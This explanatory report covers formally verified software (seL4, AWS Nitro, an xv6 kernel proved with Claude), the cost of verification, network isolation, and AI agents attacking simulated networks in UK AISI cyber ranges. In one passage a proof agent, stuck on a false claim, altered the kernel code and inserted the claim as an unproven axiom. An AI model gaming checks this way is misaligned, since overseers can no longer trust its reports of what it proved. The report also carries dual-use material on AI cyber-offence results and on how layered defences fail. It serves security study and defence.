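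The confidentiality proof uses a property called noninterference. Write *s* ≈ *t* if two states of the server look the same to an observer, for instance because they differ only in another customer's private data. For every step the engine takes, the proof has to show that

if *s* ≈ *t*, then step(*s*) ≈ step(*t*).

Suppose a step sets a public register to 1 when a private register contains 1, and to 0 otherwise. Two states that differ only in whether the private register contains 1 look the same to an observer before the step but different after it, so the step reveals the secret and the proof fails. The engine's specification makes exceptions for information that a virtual machine is allowed to reveal. A separate integrity proof shows that operations on one virtual machine do not change another's private state.

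Mulligan's announcement described the engine as correct "for all operations", which is broader than the proofs. Chong, Dockins and colleagues, including Mulligan, report that by 2026 they had covered the core calls that manage virtual machines, power management, various utility calls and part of fault handling. They had not yet covered the management of attached devices or the virtual interrupt controller, which passes signals from devices to virtual machines. The engineers separately verified the locks that coordinate the processor's cores, using different tools.

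Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* adds that the proofs assume a correct Rust compiler and correct hardware, whereas seL4's proofs cover the compiled binary on two processor types. The engine runs on all AWS machines with the company's Graviton5 chip, but not on older ones. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the code and proofs. Until they do, customers have to rely on the company's account of what the specification requires. The specification matters more here than the proof steps, which a computer has checked.

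### How verified systems fail

A verified system can fail because its specification is wrong or incomplete, because an attacker gets in through an unverified part, or because the hardware misbehaves. It can also leak secrets through timing, and its owner can misconfigure it. The evidence so far suggests that most failures come from unverified parts.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on the blog kirancodes, describes an experiment from the spring of 2026 in which a researcher had a Claude agent attack the compression library lean-zip. Ten AI agents had written and verified the library in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. The researcher first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not see that the code was verified and give up. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, with 105 million executions in total, and wrote 48 attack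 files by hand. It found no memory errors in the verified code.

It did find two other flaws. One was in the unverified code that reads archive files. A tiny file that falsely listed an enormous data size made the program run out of memory and crash. The other was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program relies on, so it affected other Lean programs too. When a program requested memory, the runtime added 24 bytes to the requested size, and for a huge request the sum wrapped around to a small number, which is the same mistake as in `may_read`. The runtime is part of the trusted computing base, which is everything that has to work correctly for the guarantee to hold.

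The clean result for the verified code is encouraging, but it can't be credited entirely to the proofs. Lean is memory-safe, so an unverified Lean library might also have had no memory errors. Fuzzers are also better at detecting crashes than wrong answers, and this test used only one model over one weekend.

lean-zip also shows how a true theorem can cover less than it seems to. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. A program that compressed nothing and handed back its input would satisfy this. The theorem also covers only files that the library itself produced, while an attacker sends files made some other way. Other theorems in lean-zip cover more of the process, but a buyer would have to read them all to know how much. The seL4 developers test their verified kernel partly for this reason, to find out whether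 the specification describes what they meant.

Older studies found the same pattern. In 2011 researchers tested C compilers on random programs. According to the seL4 Foundation, CompCert, which has a proof of correctness, was the only compiler in which they could not find a certain kind of error, despite six years of processor time. They did find faults in CompCert's front end, which was unverified at the time. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network, and found 16 bugs. Most were where verified code met unverified code, for example where a program made a false assumption about the network or file system.

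No software proof's guarantee holds if the hardware is faulty. If an attacker can flip bits in memory, a correct program works on wrong data. Heiser names radiation, running a chip too fast, and Rowhammer, in which a program disturbs memory cells by repeatedly accessing their neighbours, as causes of such faults. Rowhammer is the most worrying for a cloud company because an attacker can use it without physical access to the machine.

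Timing leaks are harder to deal with because they can occur even when the hardware works correctly. Two programs that take turns on a processor share its caches. If the first program's secret determines which data it uses, the second can time its own memory accesses and work out what the first displaced. seL4's confidentiality proof does not cover this because its model of the processor leaves out timing. Sison (2026) explains that an operating system can divide the larger caches between programs, which wastes some memory, but has to clear the smallest ones every time it switches programs.

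Proving that such measures work is harder. Liang's *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection* (2025) describes one difficulty, which is that the detailed model and the C code may give the same results but use different memory addresses, and the addresses are what leaks. Sison's *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (2026) shows that the proof was unfinished in June. It may also require changes to the processor. Lau, Bourgeat and colleagues (2024) argue that suitable hardware can keep programs from affecting each other's timing, and are working on proofs for such hardware. Meanwhile, AWS never runs two customers on the same processor core, so they do not share the caches inside it. This is a sensible precaution, but cores on the same chip usually still share a larger cache.

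Owners can also undo a guarantee through configuration. seL4's integrity theorem applies only if the owner has not given the isolated programs write access to each other. Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that downloading seL4 does not give anyone a verified system, because the configuration may be unverified or the design may connect the wrong parts. On configurations that support it, a verified start-up program can set the permissions exactly as the designer specified, but the designer can still specify the wrong ones. The conditions can also be hard to meet. According to NICTA (2013), the Australian research institute where seL4 began, the confidentiality proof in 2013 required the owner to switch off both signals from devices and their direct access to memory, which few working servers could do.

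### The helicopter and the drone

Trials with human attackers have tested whole vehicles, not just single programs. In the mid-2010s DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) put seL4 on an unmanned Boeing helicopter and had a professional team attack it. According to the blog andygauge, the attackers had the full source code but could not break out of the compartments that seL4 kept apart. In 2021 DARPA invited visitors at the hacker conference DEF CON to steal a drone protected by seL4, and Heiser reports that nobody succeeded.

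These trials show that engineers can build a useful machine around a verified kernel and that skilled people with limited time could not break in. But a failed attack, like any test, cannot rule out flaws that the attackers missed, and AI systems can now search far longer and more cheaply than either group of attackers. The flaws in the July release affected all earlier versions of the kernel on some processors, so critical flaws of this kind can go unnoticed for years.

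### Can attackers break into verified software?

People have claimed that formally verified software cannot have security bugs. Columbia Engineering (2021) introduced SeKVM, a verified hypervisor, as the first system to guarantee the security of virtual machines in the cloud through a mathematical proof. It said verification shows that "there are no hidden security bugs to worry about". That is true only if several conditions hold at once.

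The proof has to be valid. This is the safest part, because a proof assistant checks every step and the code that does the checking is small. The program running on the machine also has to match the one in the proof. It does for seL4's verified configurations on the two processor types where the proof extends to the binary. On Graviton5, the match also depends on the Rust compiler and holds only for the operations that the proofs cover.

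A proof's guarantee holds only if its assumptions are true of the actual machine. They usually are, but the seL4 crash shows that a false one can go unnoticed for more than ten years. The assumptions are much shorter than the program. For seL4, they include the correctness of about 1,500 lines of start-up and assembly code, which people and AI systems can review closely, although reviewing the hardware is far harder. Attackers can also read the assumptions and will search there first.

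The specification must also rule out everything the attacker wants to do. The specifications for seL4 and Nitro rule out reading or changing another program's memory without permission. That is substantial protection, but it doesn't prevent an attacker from learning secrets from timing.

The claim fails most often because it assumes the attacker has to get past the verified code. An intruder who logs in with an administrator's stolen password gets the administrator's rights, and the kernel is working correctly when it grants them. Likewise, a website with no login page is working correctly when it lets anyone in. In a keynote abstract in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), Anjana Rajan, a former White House cyber official, warns that every component can behave exactly as proven while the system remains unpredictable.

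The proof does guarantee that, if its assumptions are true, an intruder who controls one compartment cannot use a flaw in the verified code to get into another. Suppose the hospital runs its booking website and its ventilation controls in separate compartments on a verified kernel. An intruder who takes over the website, through PHP or anything else, cannot access the memory of the ventilation program. But if the hospital has also given the website a channel for sending commands to the ventilation, the kernel will deliver the intruder's commands too.

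## What formal verification costs and how far AI lowers the cost

Few owners have guarantees like this, because proofs have taken so much expert labour. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original proof of seL4 took about 20 person-years and roughly 200,000 lines to verify 8,700 lines of C. That is 23 lines of proof for each line of code, and about 435 lines of code verified per person-year. *lf-lean*, a February 2026 report from Theorem Labs, a company that builds AI for verification, finds a median of 2,558 lines per person-year in its survey of large projects from 2008 to 2022. If the hospital's booking program had 50,000 lines, verifying it would take about 20 person-years at the median rate and 115 at seL4's.

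Proofs are so much longer than code because a short operation can depend on facts about the whole system. Releasing a block of memory takes a line or two of code. To prove that this is safe, people have to show that no other part of the kernel still uses the block. For that they need an invariant, a condition that every operation keeps true. They have to prove that each operation preserves each invariant, so with 100 operations and 20 invariants there are 2,000 facts to prove. Most are easy, but each needs a proof that the computer can check.

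The table compares four projects. The figures for CertiKOS, another verified kernel, come from Ahn, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *PROMISE*.

| Project | Lines verified | Lines of proof | Proof per line | Who wrote the proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,700 | about 200,000 | 23 | People |
| CertiKOS | under 7,000 | nearly 200,000 | about 29 | People |
| lf-lean | about 6,000 | about 215,000 | about 36 | AI, with a little help |
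| xv6 kernel | 6,657 | 724,667 | 109 | AI, under close direction |

The ratio is a fair guide to the cost of the first two projects, but not when AI writes the proofs, because extra lines of proof then add little to the cost and nobody has to read them.

### How an AI proof agent works

A proof assistant such as Lean tracks what remains to be proved and which facts are available. The agent proposes a step, the assistant checks it, and the agent uses any error message to revise the step. Suppose the agent is proving that the repaired `may_read` is correct. It tries to turn the second check, `start <= size - length`, into *start* + *length* ≤ *size*. The assistant rejects this step because the subtraction could wrap around, and reports that the agent still has to show *length* ≤ *size*. The agent then handles the case where `length` is greater than `size` separately. In the remaining case,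 *length* ≤ *size* is an available fact, so the rejected step now works.

*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate version for seL4. A small language model suggests several next steps in a proof, and Isabelle, the proof assistant that seL4 uses, checks each one. When Isabelle rejects a step, the system tries a different command or substitutes a similar lemma (a smaller result already proved). It drops any attempt for which it can find a counterexample, ranks the rest and continues from the most promising. If the search gets stuck, the system runs an older automatic prover.

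An AI agent's success at verification depends heavily on the quality of the tool's error messages. In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, Fang and Xiong (2026) gave the same agent the same task with two tools. The agent finished within 30 minutes using Rocq, a proof assistant that shows exactly what is left to prove. It ran out of time using Dafny, which hands the work to an automatic solver. The solver often timed out, leaving the agent with little information about what to fix.

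A proof assistant checks every step, so a hallucinated proof only wastes time unless the checker has a bug. Lean (2026), a talk about the Lean proof assistant, lists several independently written checkers, whose disagreements expose bugs that a single checker would miss.

A poor specification is much harder to catch. If the specification requires only that `may_read` never approve a request outside the file, the proof assistant accepts a function that always returns false, even though that function also rejects every valid request.

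An agent can also make its task easier by adding an assumption. While verifying the xv6 kernel, an agent got stuck on a claim that was false because of a bug. On one attempt it changed the kernel's code, and on another it added the claim it needed as an axiom, which the proof assistant accepts without proof. The researchers caught the second attempt because an automatic report listed every axiom their main theorem relied on.

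### Proving seL4's theorems again

Researchers can test AI provers on theorems that people have already proved. Zhang et al. trained a model small enough to run on an organisation's own machines and tested it on 660 seL4 theorems whose proofs they had kept out of its training. It proved 341 of them, or 51.7 percent. The best earlier result, with GPT-4 on a different selection, was 27 percent. He et al. reached 77.6 percent on another seL4 test set, and working with their system cut experts' proof-writing by 71 percent on average.

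The percentages depend heavily on which theorems a test includes. In one earlier benchmark, nearly 40 percent of the theorems had one-line proofs. Even a high success rate can leave a lot undone. If a main theorem needs 20 lemmas and a system proves each with probability 0.776, independently of the others, it proves all 20 only 0.6 percent of the time, and people would have to prove the remaining four or five, on average.

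These tests also start from a finished project, in which people have already found the right lemmas and invariants, much as mathematics benchmarks start from a theorem that somebody else has stated. *VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 500 proof tasks from software projects, each with its own definitions and libraries, and found that provers tuned for mathematics transferred poorly to them.

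He and colleagues also gave GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro a seL4 theorem that people had proved in three steps. Both failed, partly because they cited lemmas that did not exist. Stronger models have since done better, and by October agents running on Claude had helped to prove a whole kernel correct.

### The xv6 kernel

xv6 is a small teaching operating system from MIT, similar in design to Unix. Its kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. In Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, two MIT researchers describe how they verified it with Claude Code in 102 days, including the time to build the framework for the proofs. Nobody had designed xv6 with verification in mind, and apart from fixing bugs the two changed little of it.

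Their theorem applies to the compiled kernel, so it doesn't rely on a correct compiler. It covers eight processor cores running at once (seL4's proofs cover one), interrupts, a disk that writes directly to memory, and power failures at any moment. It implies that no user program can corrupt the kernel's memory. It also limits what the console can print. If a user types `echo hello world`, the only possible outputs are `hello world` or one of a few listed errors. The theorem does not cover confidentiality, so one program might still learn another's data, and it does not guarantee that the system ever responds.

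The proof exposed ten bugs in the kernel and one in a user program. In one case, the agent could not prove that a lookup always returns the right file, because a program working in a deleted folder whose parent was also deleted could crash the kernel by following the link to the parent. Another bug let a processor keep running an earlier program's instructions after the kernel had loaded a new program into the same memory. A reviewer with thirty years of operating systems experience might miss either bug, but a proof cannot be finished while they remain.

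The researchers typed 6,058 prompts, about 160,000 words in all, and designed most of the intermediate layers themselves. Agents proved individual functions well once the specification was clear, but they were bad at finding useful abstractions. In the file system, for example, they reasoned about raw disk blocks until the researchers made them use files and folders. They were also weak at working out which part of the kernel may change shared data at a given moment. Several times an agent spent days adding lemmas without making progress, so the researchers threw its work away and restarted with a more precise goal.

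The Claude subscriptions cost less than $3,000, or about 45 cents per line of kernel, not counting rented computers. The subscription price understates the cost of this usage, because the agents read 174 billion tokens (the chunks of text that models process), most of them repeated, which would cost $17,000 even at ten cents per million. If both researchers worked full time, the project took 0.56 person-years, which is about 11,900 lines per person-year, or 27 times seL4's rate. Part of that gain comes from proof methods that others developed after seL4, not from AI.

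### Larger tasks with less supervision

Some agents have needed far less direction on easier material. Theorem Labs had AI models translate the 1,276 statements of a textbook on program proofs from Rocq into Lean and prove that each translation meant the same as the original. The models completed 97 percent by themselves. People then spent about 15 hours solving six hard statements that had blocked the others, and the models finished the remaining 33.

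Theorem Labs calls this a 350-fold speed-up on the proofs, comparing the 15 hours with an estimated 2.5 person-years to do them by hand. The 15 hours do not include time spent building the tools. A textbook also introduces its ideas in a helpful order, which few working programs do.

Fang and Xiong's agent received written requirements for a program that imitates a simple RISC-V processor. In half an hour, with no human help, it wrote the specifications, 1,859 lines of verified Rocq, and the proofs, then generated the C++ program. The program passed all 265 tests and survived 12 hours of fuzzing without a crash. But the agent wrote both the program and the specifications, so if it misread the requirements, both could be wrong in the same way.

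The *Vero* benchmark (Ye, Lou and colleagues, August 2026) removes that problem by having people set the specifications in advance. It gave agents 43 projects based on real software, with 2,705 specifications in total. The agents had to write both the code and the proofs, and a project counted only if they proved every specification. The best agent completed 27 projects. On ten projects, every agent failed even when it was given working code and had only to write the proofs. Most failures involved properties that span several parts of a project. Agents tended to work on each specification separately instead of building reusable lemmas.

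Newer models would probably complete more than 27. The weakness may remain even after the score improves, because it looks much like the one in xv6, where the researchers supplied the overall structure.

### From 6,657 lines to 40 million

At xv6's rate, verifying the Linux kernel would take

40,000,000 / 6,657 × 102 days ≈ 613,000 days,

or about 1,700 years, if one such team did the work in sequence. Nobody would do it that way, so it is worth seeing how quickly the number falls.

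Part of the xv6 work would not have to be repeated. Of the 1.27 million lines the agents wrote, 21 percent describe the processor and the proof method, and another 21 percent concern user programs. The kernel alone accounts for 57 percent, so if effort is proportional to lines of proof, the estimate falls from 1,700 years to about 960. A hundred teams working in parallel would then need a little under ten years with current models, or about five if better models doubled their speed.

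Checking the proofs would not be the main obstacle. The whole xv6 development takes 81 minutes to check on a 24-core machine. A development six thousand times as large would take one such machine 338 days, but many machines could share the work because most functions can be checked separately. An AI agent has since moved the xv6 proofs to Lean, where they are half as long and check about five times faster.

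The sum assumes that a line of Linux is as hard to verify as a line of xv6. It could be harder if every part of the kernel depended on every other. Theorem Labs measured something close to this. When its models tried to translate a statement together with the earlier ones it depended on, each extra dependency cut the number of successes to about a third. If one statement takes *a* attempts, a statement with *k* dependencies takes about

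*a* × 3^*k*

attempts when the model does everything at once. With nine dependencies, that is nearly 20,000 times as many. The models never succeeded with more than nine.

The solution was to prove one statement at a time and treat the earlier ones as settled. The same ten statements then take about 10 × *a* attempts. The total still grows with the amount of code, but the difficulty of each piece depends on its own size rather than the size of the whole project. The models could handle some statements in the textbook that had 61 dependencies this way.

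This works only if people can divide the program into parts with clear boundaries, but the parts of a kernel share data everywhere. In xv6, the link count stored for each file has to match the number of folder entries that point to it across the disk, which seems to require checking the whole file system after every change. The proof avoids this by giving each folder entry a kind of receipt that the file's own record must account for, so each operation needs to consider only the files it touches. Someone has to devise a similar technique for each kind of shared data, and Linux has many more kinds than xv6.

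A hundred teams is not an unreasonable number for software that most of the world's servers run, so the 1,700 years alone should not deter anyone. Finding 200 people who can do what the xv6 researchers did would be hard, and agreeing on what to prove would be harder.

### Writing and reading the specification

The researchers did not have to read the long proofs for xv6 or carefully review most of the detailed specifications. If an agent got one of those specifications wrong, the proof of the main theorem would normally fail. People do have to understand what the main theorem states. The statement takes 4,627 lines, of which 1,591 describe what the system should do and nearly all the rest describe the hardware around the processor. Another 21,000 or so lines, taken from an existing public model, describe the processor.

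The 1,591-line specification is about a quarter of the size of the kernel. At the same ratio, Linux would need almost 10 million lines of specification, and no complete one exists. A narrower theorem would be much shorter to state. For example, the statement that no program can write to another's memory hardly gets longer as the kernel grows, though its proof does. That theorem could be enough for owners who mainly want to contain intruders.

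Even experts can miss a gap in a specification. Towards the end of the xv6 project, the researchers believed they had proved that files survive a crash, but the theorem assumed that each restart returned the disk to its original state, so it did not cover crashes. An agent had recorded this in a long design document that nobody had read in full. The researchers learned of it only when they asked an agent whether all the projects were finished.

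Vero catches some of these mistakes by letting an agent submit a proof that no program could meet the specification. These proofs exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. They can't expose a specification that is too weak, like the crash theorem, because a program can meet it.

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes how Hickey, a verification specialist, directed a group of AI agents that produced a compiler, a small operating system layer and a processor design in five weeks. For each result, the agents also had to write a simpler restatement and prove that it followed from the full theorem. Someone who reads only the restatement may therefore miss part of what the agents proved, but will not think they proved more than they did.

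No incorrect proof got into Hickey's records, but during two weeks of the mathematical work the checks caught 255 other errors, including outdated citations and measurements applied too broadly. In the first version Hickey submitted for manufacture, only 288 of the chip's 902 one-bit storage cells came from verified designs. Agents had written the designs for the rest without a proof. Throughout the work, Hickey still had to decide what to ask for and to read what the agents had proved.

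Sometimes an existing program can serve as the specification. Theorem Labs wrote one general rule for what counts as a correct translation, and its software produced the exact statement to prove for each of the 1,276 cases. Developers could use the same approach to determine whether a Rust version of an old C program behaves like the original.

Existing tests are another source of specifications. *FVSpec* (Dougherty, von Hippel and colleagues, Galois) collected 11,039 tests from Python projects that state a general rule, such as that sorting a list twice gives the same result as sorting it once. Its AI system could turn only a quarter of them into Lean specifications. The system had to work out which rule the test's author had in mind and describe in Lean how Python behaves, which is difficult because Python lets programs do so much while they run. The hospital's website is more likely to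 use a language like Python or PHP than the carefully restricted Rust of Amazon's isolation engine.

### Keeping the model and the proofs up to date

A proof about a kernel needs a description of the hardware, and AI does not ensure that the hardware matches it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran 77 tests comparing their description with an emulator, a real RISC-V board and a simulated processor, and found 35 differences. Many were harmless, but they had to change their model of the disk and redo part of the proof because the model carried out requests in order, while the emulator's disk sometimes reordered them. They also found a bug in the public RISC-V model that could bring back a memory mapping another core had just removed. Servers with Intel or Arm processors would need their own models, and many of the devices attached to them have no formal description.

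Changing the software used to be just as troublesome, because a small edit could break a large proof. With provers that rely on automatic solvers, the cause was often hard to see. The xv6 proof should be especially fragile, since recompiling the kernel can change almost every address in it. The researchers updated the proof for a new version of the kernel 26 times. In the 25 cases they could time, an agent needed a median of 35 minutes and two prompts to repair the proofs. The longest repair took 12.2 hours, because the new code contained an extra check and the specification had to change too.

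That is quick enough for most security patches. At the median rate, the 20 or so kernel CVEs that Linux publishes each day would take under 12 hours of agent time, although Linux also gets many changes without a CVE. Where a good specification exists, reviewers of AI-written patches can then focus on what the specification doesn't cover.

### All the code, or only the critical parts

In one respect, the results from 2026 strengthen Galois's argument that defenders cannot win by patching, because proof has become much cheaper. But searching for bugs has become much cheaper too. OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel cost about 3 cents a line, while the xv6 project spent 45 cents a line on subscriptions, not counting the time of two experts. Unlike a proof, though, the search cannot show how many flaws are left.

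The alternative is to verify a small component that restricts what the rest of the system can do, as Amazon did with its isolation engine. At xv6's rate, one team could verify a 10,000-line component in about five months. A flaw in the millions of lines outside it would still matter to whoever relies on that code, but it would not give an attacker control of the whole machine. But engineers may first have to redesign the system, as Amazon's did, so that the unverified code cannot bypass the verified component.

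For now, the second approach is the better use of scarce experts. Proof is most useful for code such as a hypervisor or a cryptography library, and much of that code is small enough to verify. It is less useful for a booking website, where nobody has a full specification, the code changes every week, and many of the likely flaws are missing permission checks, which a specification could easily omit too. It makes more sense to keep patching the website and put a verified barrier around it.

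As proofs take less work, more code will be worth verifying. At the rate xv6 was verified, one team would need a little over four years to verify a component of 100,000 lines, which is too slow for most companies but feasible for a large cloud provider with several teams. The programs to verify first are those that many organisations share and that change slowly, because one proof then protects all those organisations and seldom needs a new specification.

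## Isolation: limiting what an intruder can reach

A barrier around the booking website works even if the hospital never finds the flaws in it. Isolation requires something that blocks the website from contacting the ventilation controls. A hospital rule against this isn't enough, because an intruder won't follow it. The forms of isolation differ mainly in what does the blocking.

### From sandboxes to missing cables

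In a process sandbox, the operating system's kernel gives each running program its own memory and refuses requests the program has no need to make, such as opening other programs' files. Containers, which package a program with the files it needs, work in much the same way, and the containers on a machine normally share one kernel. An intruder who can exploit a suitable kernel flaw can escape from any of these sandboxes or containers. OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel suggests that there are many such flaws, although a strict sandbox also blocks many of the requests an intruder would need to exploit them.

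Each virtual machine has its own kernel, so an intruder who exploits a flaw in that kernel gains control of only that virtual machine. The hypervisor uses processor features to isolate it from the others. A hypervisor handles fewer kinds of request than a kernel, so there is less to attack, and the part that enforces isolation can be small enough to prove correct.

Network segmentation divides a network into zones, and firewalls between the zones pass only the connections that their rules permit. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Preparing Your Networks for the "AI Storm"* (2026), a guide sponsored by Cisco, distinguishes macrosegmentation, which separates business units or whole applications, from microsegmentation, which lets each program contact only the others it needs. Zero trust also checks who is requesting access and in what circumstances, so being inside the network is no longer enough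 to get access. All of these methods depend on rules that people write and on devices that can have flaws.

A one-way gateway, or data diode, typically sends data through an optical fibre with a light source at one end and only a light sensor at the other. The hospital's ventilation controller can report temperatures to the office network through it, but no software flaw can make the sensor send commands back. Physical disconnection, often called an air gap, leaves no cable or radio link. Data still has to get in and out, usually on a USB drive or a technician's laptop, so the protection depends on what people carry across.

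The Cloud Security Alliance recommends that operational technology have no route to the internet. Where that is impossible, it suggests collecting readings through a data diode. Failing that, it suggests at least two firewalls in series from different makers, so that an attacker needs more than one zero-day to get in.

### What one compromised machine can reach

A network can be modelled as a set of machines and a list of permitted connections, where a connection from A to B means that A may contact B. A machine's reach is the number of other machines an intruder could get to from it by following any chain of permitted connections. This is a worst case, since the intruder still needs a vulnerability or a stolen credential at every step. Now that vulnerabilities are easier to find, the worst case is more realistic than it used to be.

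Suppose the hospital has ten machines: the booking website, a booking database, a records server, a file server, three office computers, a ventilation console, a ventilation controller and an administration server. On a flat network, every machine is allowed to contact every other, which makes 90 connections, counting each direction separately. An intruder on any machine can reach the other nine.

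The hospital then installs firewalls and permits only the 17 connections that its staff say they need:

- The website contacts the booking database, which passes new appointments to the records server.
- The records server saves letters on the file server, which reports its status to the administration server.
- The three office computers contact the records server.
- The console contacts the ventilation controller.
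- The administration server contacts all nine other machines.

The hospital later changes two of these connections. The records server now fetches appointments from the booking database instead of receiving them, and the administration server requests the file server's status instead of waiting for a report. The table shows each machine's reach.

| First machine compromised | Flat network | 17 connections | After the two changes |
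|---|---|---|---|
| Website | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Booking database | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Records server | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| File server | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Each office computer | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| Ventilation console | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Ventilation controller | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Administration server | 9 | 9 | 9 |

After the hospital removed 73 connections, an intruder who started on the website could still reach every other machine, by going through the database, the records server and the file server to the administration server, which connected to everything else. Removing those connections lowered average reach only from 9 to 7.3. Changing two more broke the chain and lowered it to 2.2. The number of connections a firewall blocks is therefore a poor measure of isolation. Defenders have to trace the chains of connections, starting with those that end at an administration server.

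The model leaves out some ways an intruder can move between machines. For example, after the changes, the records server still reads data from a database that an intruder may control. A flaw in how the server handles that data could let the intruder in, even though the server opens the connection. Limiting the exchange to appointments gives the intruder much less opportunity to attack the server than free access would, but doesn't remove the risk.

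### Three barriers and a thousand attempts

Each firewall, hypervisor or sandbox along a chain is a barrier that an intruder has to get through. Suppose there are three barriers, each of which fails in 10 percent of attempts. If they fail independently, an attempt gets through all three with probability

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or 0.1 percent. That was good protection when every attempt took a skilled person several days. But the chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds is

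1 − (1 − 0.001)^*n*,

which is 63 percent for 1,000 attempts.

Now suppose there is also a 2 percent chance that a single flaw opens all three barriers. It could be a library that all three products contain, or a password that works on all of them. The chance for one attempt becomes

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 0.021,

about 21 times as high. The next table adds a fourth barrier to each arrangement.

| Arrangement | One attempt | 1,000 attempts |
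|---|---|---|
| Three independent barriers | 0.1% | 63% |
| Four independent barriers | 0.01% | 10% |
| Three barriers, 2% chance of a shared flaw | 2.1% | almost certain |
| Four barriers, 2% chance of a shared flaw | 2.0% | almost certain |

Adding a fourth independent barrier cuts the chance that a single attempt succeeds to a tenth of what it was with three, but the chance hardly changes if the new barrier shares a flaw with the others. In that case, money is better spent on removing the shared flaw than on buying another barrier. Using firewalls from different makers helps because they are less likely to have the same flaws, though it helps less if they contain the same open-source library or accept the same administrator's password.

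The barriers also have to be placed one behind another. If two firewalls guard separate routes to the same server, an intruder needs to get past only one of them. If each firewall fails 10 percent of the time, 19 percent of intruders who try both routes will get through, compared with 1 percent if the same firewalls are placed in a row.

Automation weakens layered defence by letting attackers make a thousand attempts with little effort. The table describes an attacker who tries a thousand organisations, with each attempt succeeding or failing independently. Repeated attempts on one organisation are less independent, because an attack that failed yesterday will usually fail today if neither side has changed anything.

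Better models also raise an attacker's chance of getting through each barrier, and this can matter more. When barriers are independent, these chances multiply, so a modest increase at each one can greatly weaken the layers as a whole. If each of three barriers fails in 50 percent of attempts instead of 10 percent, an attempt gets through all three 12.5 percent of the time instead of 0.1 percent, which is 125 times as often.

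### AI attackers on simulated networks

The best public evidence on how AI models cope with layered defenses comes from the cyber ranges of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk by one of their designers, describes the layouts as complicated enough that an agent has to backtrack and use a vulnerability it found in one part of the network against another part. Such a vulnerability is the shared flaw in the arithmetic above.

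AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. A human expert would need an estimated 14 hours to complete it. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on both ranges. The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent, and an attacker needs more money but no more skill to do this.

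Soon afterwards, in April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version finished both ranges in May. NIST, the US standards agency, tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), on The Last Ones. It found that Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models, which reached step 28.5 on average.

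| Range | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-4o (August 2024) | 1.7 steps on average |
| The Last Ones | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 9.8 steps on average |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | Step 17 on average, 1 of 10 attempts completed |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, May 2026 version | 6 of 10 attempts completed |
| Cooling Tower | Newest models in February 2026 | 1.2 to 1.4 steps on average |
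| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, May 2026 version | 3 of 10 attempts completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | No attempt completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | All 11 finished runs completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs completed |

GPT-4o and Opus 4.6 had 10 million tokens per attempt in these figures, while Kimi K3 had 100 million, so the difference in budget explains part of the gap between them. It doesn't explain all of the progress, because in a chart from The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, older models such as GPT-4o level off early, while the newest keep improving past a million tokens.

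Zero Energy is the most relevant of the three ranges because AISI built it to be secure and did not plant a way in. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the range as the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. The corporate, management and research networks each have a separate system of accounts and permissions. Administrators have a dedicated workstation for their most sensitive work, and each machine runs automatic protection. The models started with a connection to the network but no account, and had to gain administrative control of the Windows machines in the research network.

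GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. AISI's chief executive had expected Zero Energy to hold for much longer.

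These results fit the reversed multiplication better than the idea of an attacker failing a thousand times and then getting lucky. The older model never got through and the newer ones always did, which suggests that the barriers failed once models reached a certain level of ability. Twelve successes in twelve attempts are still compatible with a true success rate of about 78 percent. A defender who tested Zero Energy with GPT-5.6 Sol would have concluded that it was safe.

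Part of the segmentation was missing in this test, so the result does not show that segmentation fails against such models. A misconfigured router let the models disguise their connections as internal and reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI had spent five months on the range with help from the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC had reviewed its design. Larger networks probably contain many mistakes like this, given that one survived in a small network built by specialists.

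Other conditions also favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the machines lacked patches from September onwards. It had also turned off a Windows feature that might have closed some routes by using a hypervisor to keep login secrets away from the rest of the system. The network had no cloud login service, which most real companies rely on. But it also had no real users or legacy systems, both of which usually make an intruder's work easier.

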